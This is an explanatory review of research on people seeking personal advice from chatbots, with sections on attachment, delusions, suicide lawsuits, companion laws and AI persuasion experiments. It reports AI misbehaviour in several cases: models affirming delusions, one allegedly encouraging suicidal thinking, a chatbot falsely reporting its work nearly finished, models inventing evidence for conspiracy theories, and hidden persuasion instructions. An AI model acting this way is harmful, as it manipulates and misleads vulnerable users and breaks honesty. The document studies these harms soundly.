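| Expressing oneself | *Ghost-writer*: "Write her an apology." | *Editor*: "Make my apology shorter." |

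Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each message to one of these roles or to none. On a sample of 219 messages, it chose the same label as two human experts 72% and 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the nine labels were equally likely, chance agreement would be 11%. Agreement of 72% then gives a kappa, which corrects for chance, of about 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with each other about as well, at 0.67. Gemini was therefore roughly as consistent as a person on a task where people often disagree.

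The researchers applied these labels to about 60,000 messages from WildChat and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. More than 90% of requests were oracle-style when people wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, compared with about half when they were choosing what to do or expressing themselves.

The 90% figure may reflect how people normally ask questions more than it reflects deference. People naturally ask friends "Is she angry with me?" too, and hardly anyone would ask them for a list of possible interpretations. People can also ask for a verdict and then ignore it.

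An experiment within the study tried to separate the two. Each of 520 people discussed a real decision with a partner labelled as AI or as another participant. Oracle-style messages made up 20.0% of those sent to the supposed AI and 11.1% of those sent to the supposed human. But the supposed human was also a language model, instructed to act like a person, so its different replies may explain part of the gap.

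Cheng and colleagues also analyzed the conversations from the three-week trial. Oracle-style messages made up 5.4% of the total with the flattering chatbot and 5.5% with the challenging one, compared with 4.4% with the neutral one. A chatbot that argues with people may therefore prompt as many such questions as one that flatters them. The rate did not grow faster in any group than in the others.

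### Changes over several years

In WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of oracle-style requests did not change significantly, but people asked the model to interpret things more often and asked it for options less often.

Fifty-two Americans donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories to Cheng and colleagues, a total of 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Within the same person's history, the odds that a personal question was oracle-style rose 40% a year. At that rate, someone who asked half of her personal questions this way would ask 58% of them this way a year later and 66% after two years.

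Yet oracle-style requests did not significantly increase as a share of all messages. This is possible because people were also using AI more for everything else. Suppose a donor sends 1,000 messages in one year, including 200 personal ones, and 100 of those are oracle-style. The next year she sends 2,000, including 345 personal ones, and 200 of those are oracle-style. Oracle-style requests rise from 50% to 58% of her personal messages but stay at 10% of all her messages.

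The flat share suggests that requests for verdicts aren't displacing other uses of chatbots. But the number of oracle-style requests from the donors more than doubled each year, and how many decisions people hand over probably affects their habits more than how much code they write in between. The share also stayed flat partly because requests for ghost-writing fell. Without the two writing roles, oracle-style requests also rose as a share of all messages.

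The donors were not typical users, because the researchers recruited people who already used AI regularly for personal matters. Only 52 of the 139 who qualified completed the study. Someone who asked a chatbot about everything in 2024, disliked the results and stopped would not have qualified, so the sample was more likely to show a rise. The models also changed over these years, which may have led people to ask different questions.

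Before seeing an analysis of their histories, donors ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. When an oracle role was in a donor's actual top three, the donor left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. One donor wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

Some of this under-reporting may come from the wording. The survey described oracle use as asking AI to "tell me what to think or do", and someone who asks whether a text sounds angry may not think that description fits. Even so, people may well understate how much they defer to AI when surveys ask them about it. After seeing the analysis, 19 donors said they intended to use AI less in this way, but the researchers didn't check whether they did.

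### Company-held data and models judging models

Companies decide which usage figures to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the researcher Anka Reuel told Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations that users agreed to share, from seven existing collections. That is enough to test some of the companies' claims, but few of those conversations would involve anything as rare as severe reality distortion (about 19, at the rate reported for Claude).

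Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how the company let outside researchers design studies of its data in the spring of 2026. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied coding.

The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. This is some evidence against the fear that people follow AI uncritically, though a tenant can rewrite Claude's letter to her landlord without checking whether it gets the law right.

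Early results from Oxford show that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it disagreed or refused. The correlation doesn't show who influenced whom, since a cheerful user may draw warmer replies.

Anthropic could ask for changes to protect privacy, prevent misuse, keep its secrets or correct errors, but the outside researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. The company also chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis, and altered or removed clusters covering 3 to 4% of the conversations. It says it did this only where a cluster described how users got around its safeguards. The outside researchers never saw the conversations themselves, so they too relied on Claude's reading of them.

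Anthropic warns that Claude can misread conversations. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so Claude can label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is. These problems affect Sharma and colleagues' descriptions of disturbing conversations more than their main rates, which came from classifiers that could answer "none". Anthropic also withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

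Claude may also be too lenient when it judges its own conversations. If it was trained to treat a certain kind of reassurance as good, it may not flag that reassurance in a transcript. Using another company's model helps somewhat, but models trained on similar text and human ratings could miss the same problems.

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing users afterwards. The donated histories come closer to showing the effects of advice because they cover years. A woman who asks in May whether to take a job may ask about her new boss in September. However, to protect her privacy, Cheng and colleagues received only labels and dates, so they would know that she asked for a decision and later for an interpretation, but not whether she took the job.

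## Surveys, interviews and case reports

Researchers would have to ask that woman whether she took the job and whether she also talked it over with her father. She may misremember or want to look sensible, but she knows about her life outside the chat. When advice goes badly wrong, doctors and lawyers sometimes reconstruct what happened in a single case.

### Who asks for personal support

When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. The Next Web (2026) reports that 4% used them for companionship. Younger adults were more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew surveys teenagers separately. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 16% of U.S.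 teens use AI for casual conversation.

Researchers who asked different questions got higher figures. In *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, the Korean journalist 김 (2026) describes an American survey by the *Washington Post* and Elon University in which 27% of respondents took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots. Half of them said it made them feel better when stressed or upset. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of users in severe distress.

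These figures conflict less than they seem to. Pew counted all adults, including those who never use a chatbot. If half of adults use one, 10% of adults would be 20% of users. The category "personal, emotional or social questions" also includes asking what to write in a colleague's leaving card, which few people would call emotional support. The higher figure for people in distress doesn't show that AI caused their distress, because people already in distress have a reason to look for help.

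Many Americans doubt that this kind of use helps. In another Pew survey, in June 2026, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of adults under 30, the age group that uses chatbots most for support, said chatbots do more to hurt. These answers suggest that many young adults use chatbots this way, or live among people who do, without thinking well of the practice, but they are not evidence of how it affects lonely people.

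### As well as a person, or instead of one

Pew's survey answers don't show whether people confide in chatbots as well as other people or instead of them. To measure how often chatbots replace other people, pollsters would have to ask whom respondents would otherwise have talked to, and few do.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025. A third of those who had used AI companions said they had discussed something important with one instead of with a person. Yet 80% of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions. A teenager could fit both findings if she sees her friends every day but takes one subject, perhaps the one that matters most, to the chatbot. The survey can't show whether, without the chatbot, she would have told a friend or kept it to herself.

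Figures on mentors, teachers and clergy are scarcer still. A South Korean recruitment company asked 1,110 young jobseekers whom they go to first with a worry, 김 reports. Friends came first at 31% and AI second at 26%, followed by family (18%), partners (13%), mentors (5%) and professional counsellors (4%). A company's poll of jobseekers deserves limited weight, and without an earlier poll nobody can say whom AI replaced. If the 26% who chose AI would otherwise have split across the other choices in the same proportions as everyone else, friends would have had 42% and mentors about 7%. AI would then have taken 11 percentage points from friends and less than two from mentors, mainly because few people went to a mentor first anyway.

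In the same poll, 70% of respondents had confided in AI, and 76% of those said they had acted on its advice. Self-reported figures like these are probably too high, as they seemed to be in the British trial of personal advice.

### Fifty-one daily users

Long interviews can uncover personal history that a tick-box answer leaves out. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, and many participants scrolled through their chat histories as they talked. Researchers also interviewed four participants in each country together with a friend or relative. Google paid for the study and employs several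 of its authors.

Participants most often reported a stronger sense of *agency*, meaning the ability to act in ways that shape the world around them. Some of their examples count against the fear that AI makes people passive. A father in Singapore who had known nothing about support services for his autistic son studied the subject with a chatbot, and then felt able to test whether the clinicians were any good. Others felt they thought more clearly, understood their own moods or spoke better at work. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions, and hardly any thought they could influence how AI would affect society.

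Errors seldom stopped these people from using chatbots. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself but kept using the chatbot, because she believed it had earlier helped her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Sal, a medical student, relied on a chatbot without trusting it. After finding that it had invented a key figure in its investment advice, he said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first ..."

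Beacock and colleagues conclude that users judge AI more by whether using it makes them feel capable than by how well it works. If they feel capable, they forgive its mistakes. This would explain why people keep using chatbots they call unreliable, but feeling capable is a poor guide to when to rely on one. Teddy, a salesman, had a better rule, which was to accept a risk of error if a mistake would do him little harm.

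People's circumstances also seemed to matter. People with unpredictable lives used AI for more sensitive matters and reported the biggest gains. Those who doubted themselves were more inclined to treat it as their superior. Lila repeatedly rewrote work emails with ChatGPT, then berated herself for the lost time. She said she believed that whatever it wrote was much better than anything she could write, and that she had thought this way about herself all her life.

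People who say that AI has made them more capable may be wrong. The Turkish pupils who had practised with a plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and most of the people who donated their chat histories misjudged what they used AI for. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory, or may leave people with weaker skills later. One participant, Travis, worried about this when he caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Like the donated histories, the study did not include people who had given up on AI.

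Still, an interview can show what a test would miss. Angela, who had several jobs, called her chatbot her adviser and her "big sister", and said of her best friend that she "used to be my ChatGPT". On a survey, she would look like a plain case of a chatbot displacing a friend. But she had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. Her friend may have drifted away before she turned to the chatbot, or Angela may have drifted away because the chatbot was easier. She credits it with helping her leave her partner, reverse her prediabetes and get an abusive manager fired, and someone with nobody else to ask may reasonably prefer a chatbot's advice to none.

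### Attachment and the end of GPT-4o

Psychologists would call Angela's relationship with her "big sister" an attachment only if she sought it out when frightened, felt safe enough to explore because it was there, and suffered when they were apart. A person with a behavioural addiction has lost control of the habit and carries on despite serious harm, so heavy use alone doesn't qualify. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of attachment to chatbots and concluded that researchers had established neither true attachment nor addiction.

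Twelve studies can't rule out either possibility, partly because researchers often adapt their questionnaires from work on human relationships or drug use. A translator who uses a chatbot for nine hours a day, and would be upset to lose it, could score high on such a questionnaire even if nothing is wrong with her.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model used in many of the flattery experiments, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, some in the language of bereavement, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so that was several hundred thousand people.

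Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest. Some people had built their working routines around GPT-4o, others mourned a companion, and many were angry that nobody had given them a choice. Distress at separation is one of the signs of attachment, so the grief is some evidence that these users were attached to the model. But contented or indifferent users had no reason to post, and the posts can't show how the mourners were six months later. Researchers who had already been following a group of users could have checked whether people rang their friends more after the model was gone or moved to another model.

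### Chatbots and delusions

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Newspapers now use the term "AI psychosis", which is not a recognized diagnosis.

In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. After a long stretch without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left a digital version of himself. It first replied that it could not bring him back, but as she kept asking, it mentioned emerging tools for "digital resurrection" and told her that she was not crazy. She needed hospital treatment, recovered on antipsychotic drugs, and relapsed about three months later.

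The doctors could see from the chats how the belief developed and how the chatbot pushed back less over time. They could not tell whether she would have fallen ill without the chatbot, because she was also short of sleep, took prescribed stimulants, and had a history of depression and anxiety. When doctors suspect that a drug causes a symptom, they often stop the drug, then see whether the symptom returns when the patient restarts it. She did relapse after going back to the chatbot, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medicine and was again sleeping badly.

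The same year, doctors in Seattle described a patient who had no delusion to start with. The 60-year-old man wanted to cut chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic, and he arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. This is a clear case of over-reliance, though the doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT and so could not check what he had asked or whether the answer included a warning.

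Østergaard's team searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 people in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors who don't ask about chatbots may not record their use. It could also be lower, because some patients may have talked to a chatbot about delusions that would have grown anyway. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations isn't limited by what doctors record or by a small number of cases, but it doesn't identify which users were ill.

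### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him harmful information, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. According to the complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), the chatbot drew him deeper into hopelessness where "a trusted human may have responded with concern". If the allegations are true, ChatGPT took the place of the people around him and also made it harder for them to help.

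The family is suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, it argued that the teen had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

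The case has not reached a verdict. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that at the end of January 2026 a judge ordered the case to be coordinated with a dozen similar suits. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newer suits, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death.

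The judge has yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a design defect caused the harm, even if the company was careful. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, in which case the families would have to prove that the company was careless. In an earlier suit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, a federal judge rejected nearly all of the defendants' attempts to have the case dismissed, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

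Some lawsuits allege that ChatGPT worsened users' delusions. Fortune (2025) reports that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, claim the chatbot intensified her son's paranoia and directed it at her before he killed her and himself. In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

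On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight separate investigations that reached the same result.

Even the number of private suits is a poor guide to how common the harm is, because families sue after they have found the chats, heard of other cases and met a lawyer willing to act. Use of a chatbot before a suicide is also weak evidence of harm. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, so the fact that someone who died had used ChatGPT is almost no evidence against it. These cases matter because of what ChatGPT wrote to the users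 who died, which is much better evidence.

Court cases don't include the people a chatbot helped. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. Neither these students nor the families in the court cases can know what would have happened without the chatbot, and the students' answers don't excuse a dangerous reply to somebody else. But nobody has counted both the people chatbots helped and the people in cases like those in court, so we don't know whether chatbots raise or lower the number of deaths overall.

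### What the companion laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to crisis services. They differ in other ways:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it isn't human | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours in a continuing conversation | Whenever a reasonable person might be misled |
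| Extra rules for known minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; measures against sexually explicit material |
| Who can enforce it | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | People harmed by a violation, who can claim at least $1,000 for each one |

The reminders are based on the idea that people are harmed because they forget they are talking to software. That may be true of some people, but Raine's parents don't need to show that their son mistook ChatGPT for a person, and Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling a flattering reply as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. A three-hour timer may also miss many heavy users. A boy who talks to a companion for 20 minutes nine times a day spends three hours with it but might never see the mid-conversation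 notice.

No published trial seems to have tested these reminders on companion users. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that the reminders could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't gossip or judge, and telling a lonely person that her only listener isn't real may make her feel lonelier. This too is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by varying how often an app's users see the reminder and later asking them how they are and whom they have talked to.

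The crisis procedures look more useful because they apply at the moment of danger, but they aren't sufficient on their own. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, a chatbot can keep recommending help while the user keeps talking to it. From July 2027 California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the reports won't show how many of those users called.

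## Experiments on AI persuasion with true and false claims

Persuasion experiments can show how far a chatbot changed someone's mind because they measure what the person believed beforehand, which lawsuits and case reports don't. In the usual design, a participant rates from 0 to 100 how far she agrees with a statement such as "Britain should build more prisons". She then chats for about ten minutes with a language model instructed to persuade her, and rates the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, either have no conversation or chat about something harmless. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. Some researchers contact everyone again weeks later to see how much of the effect remains.

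### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain. The average condition moved people's views by 9.4 points.

Larger models persuaded people better, but size mattered less than what developers did after the initial training. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade a person most, and sent that reply. This raised a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about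 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

Models told to use many facts and pieces of evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how many people worry about tailored propaganda. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. It found no clear advantage for interaction either, but in the much larger British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

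Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by AI models. It rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it wasn't. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by about 16 points. They made 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

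The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model makes inaccurate claims when it has to keep producing facts and runs out of good ones.

### Voters in three countries

Also in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments with voters. In the American experiment, a couple of months before the 2024 election, 2,306 people chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

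The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, Scientific American reports. Opposition supporters there shifted by up to ten points, and roughly one participant in ten changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Americans may have shifted less because they had already heard almost everything about Trump, though the experiments didn't test this.

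Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its success didn't depend on hiding its purpose. But according to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, the models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If a model can produce more good arguments for one candidate than for another, telling it to be fair won't fully correct the imbalance.

### Conspiracy theories in both directions

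In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end near 64. The reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

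In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and their public dataset contained errors. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, which still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

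Later experiments extended the method. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), it reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. Belief fell most among the firmest believers, who also had the most room to fall. According to *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026), the method also works on theories that are still emerging.

A method that reduces belief in conspiracy theories might also be able to increase it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

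| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, true claims had no reliable advantage over false ones unless someone built in an advantage. True claims did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people gave higher ratings to the arguments of the model that promoted the theory, and said it gave them more new information.

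After a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims, people believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o raised this to 99% with invented evidence, and the correction brought it down to 10%. However, everyone who had heard the false claims was corrected straight away, which wouldn't happen outside an experiment.

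Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, without significantly weakening its arguments against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people with selected truths, a tactic called *paltering*. A model might correctly mention that the CIA once gave people LSD without their knowledge, and leave the reader to conclude that the government would also secretly spray chemicals from planes.

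Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories the researchers told it to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The other three companies' models mostly complied. About 89% of Gemini's claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude changed people's beliefs at least as much. This fits the British finding that falsehoods themselves add little persuasive power. It also suggests that developers could make models much more truthful without making them worse at defending the truth.

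Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised the share by at most nine points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody actually posted anything.

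### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for sport or for a living. In typed conversations, each persuader tried to change participants' views on British political issues. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 and paid elite debaters, including four world champions, to research the issues beforehand.

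| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but the improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

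Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The format also suited the AI, since the conversations were typed and all the persuaders were strangers. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, where they might do better.

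The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI about donating gave 21p more on average than people who had chatted about something else, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 7p. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

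### What a shift of four points could do

An average shift of four points may mean that everyone moved by four, or that one person in ten moved by 40. The effect on votes also depends on where people start. On a scale from 0 (firm support for Trump) to 100 (firm support for Harris), a four-point move toward Harris might change the vote of someone who starts at 48, but not of someone who starts at 20.

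The effect on an election therefore depends on how many people are near the middle. In Canada and Poland, about one person in ten switched when the shift was about ten points, or one in a hundred per point. In a country of 10 million voters with the same ratio, a four-point shift among everyone would make 400,000 people switch. If only one voter in 20 had the conversation, 20,000 would switch. The gap between two candidates would then change by 40,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

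But opinions drift back, and in the 2025 British experiments between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month. At 40%, a four-point effect would shrink to 1.6 points, and the 20,000 switchers to about 8,000. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, so about a seventh was left. If it had faded at the monthly rate seen in the British experiments, less than 1% would have been left after six months. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments used different models, but together they suggest that most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts. A campaign would therefore get far more from conversations in the final week than from conversations in the spring.

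### Outside the survey

Sceptics object that arguments can persuade only people who read them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts the cost of a conversation on a survey site at about $2.39, but a real campaign would need voters to opt in. Participants in the 2025 British experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have left after two without losing their fee, so payment doesn't fully explain their patience. However, they had signed up to answer questions, which most voters never do.

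Rival messages would also weaken the effects. Most of these experiments presented one side, while voters hear from both parties, their families and the news. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

The best evidence for the sceptics is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had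 one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. These shifts equal about 1 and 12 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The hidden campaign shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

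The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were brief. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it, which would give a company some reason to hold back.

The experiment tested one cautious instruction on one issue, whereas a company could train its model to persuade, or steer many answers at once. Still, the effects were much smaller here than the large ones found in survey experiments, and anyone who uses those experiments to predict the effects of ordinary use has to explain the difference.

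### When people ask for advice

A chatbot that promotes basic income needs an opening to bring it up, and a person who asks an adviser a question provides one. In Britain, about 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 election. Velez and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that looks much smaller. In late September 2026, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. But if such conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one over eight weeks.

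Velez and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles asking for advice. Before the main experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open argument about basic income and five times as much as eight weeks of hidden remarks. Three weeks later, 60% of the effect remained. So a hidden slant can work fairly well once people are discussing the subject, though these users were paid to discuss it.

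Repeated advice could also renew an effect before it faded. The weekly surveys on basic income showed no sign that effects accumulated, but most users had seen few arguments. It is also unclear whether regular users are easier to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while those who used it often changed theirs less.

Anthropic found people asking for guidance about their own lives in 6% of conversations with Claude, which suggests that they bring it many more personal questions than election questions. Rival campaigns can dispute what a chatbot says about an election, but nobody can dispute what it tells a woman about her marriage unless she repeats it to them. These experiments dealt with politics, conspiracy theories and charity, so they don't show how far a hidden slant would move her. She knows her husband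 far better than most voters know a policy, which should make her harder to persuade, but she may also be more desperate for an answer.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI used in democratic debate must leave people able to reflect and choose "without manipulation or undue influence". They object to technologies that distort the information people need, secretly limit their options or press them towards particular conclusions. Taken literally, the last objection would rule out both the chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories and a friend who argues hard against driving home drunk. Arguing for a conclusion doesn't by itself take away anyone's freedom to reject it.

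A more useful test is whether the persuasion would still work if the person knew how it was done. If someone learns that a chatbot was instructed to argue against her theory, she can still look up the chatbot's evidence, which is just as strong as before. The LSD example stops being persuasive once someone supplies the missing context. The hidden campaign for or against basic income depended on users not noticing it, so it fails the test even if every sentence was true.

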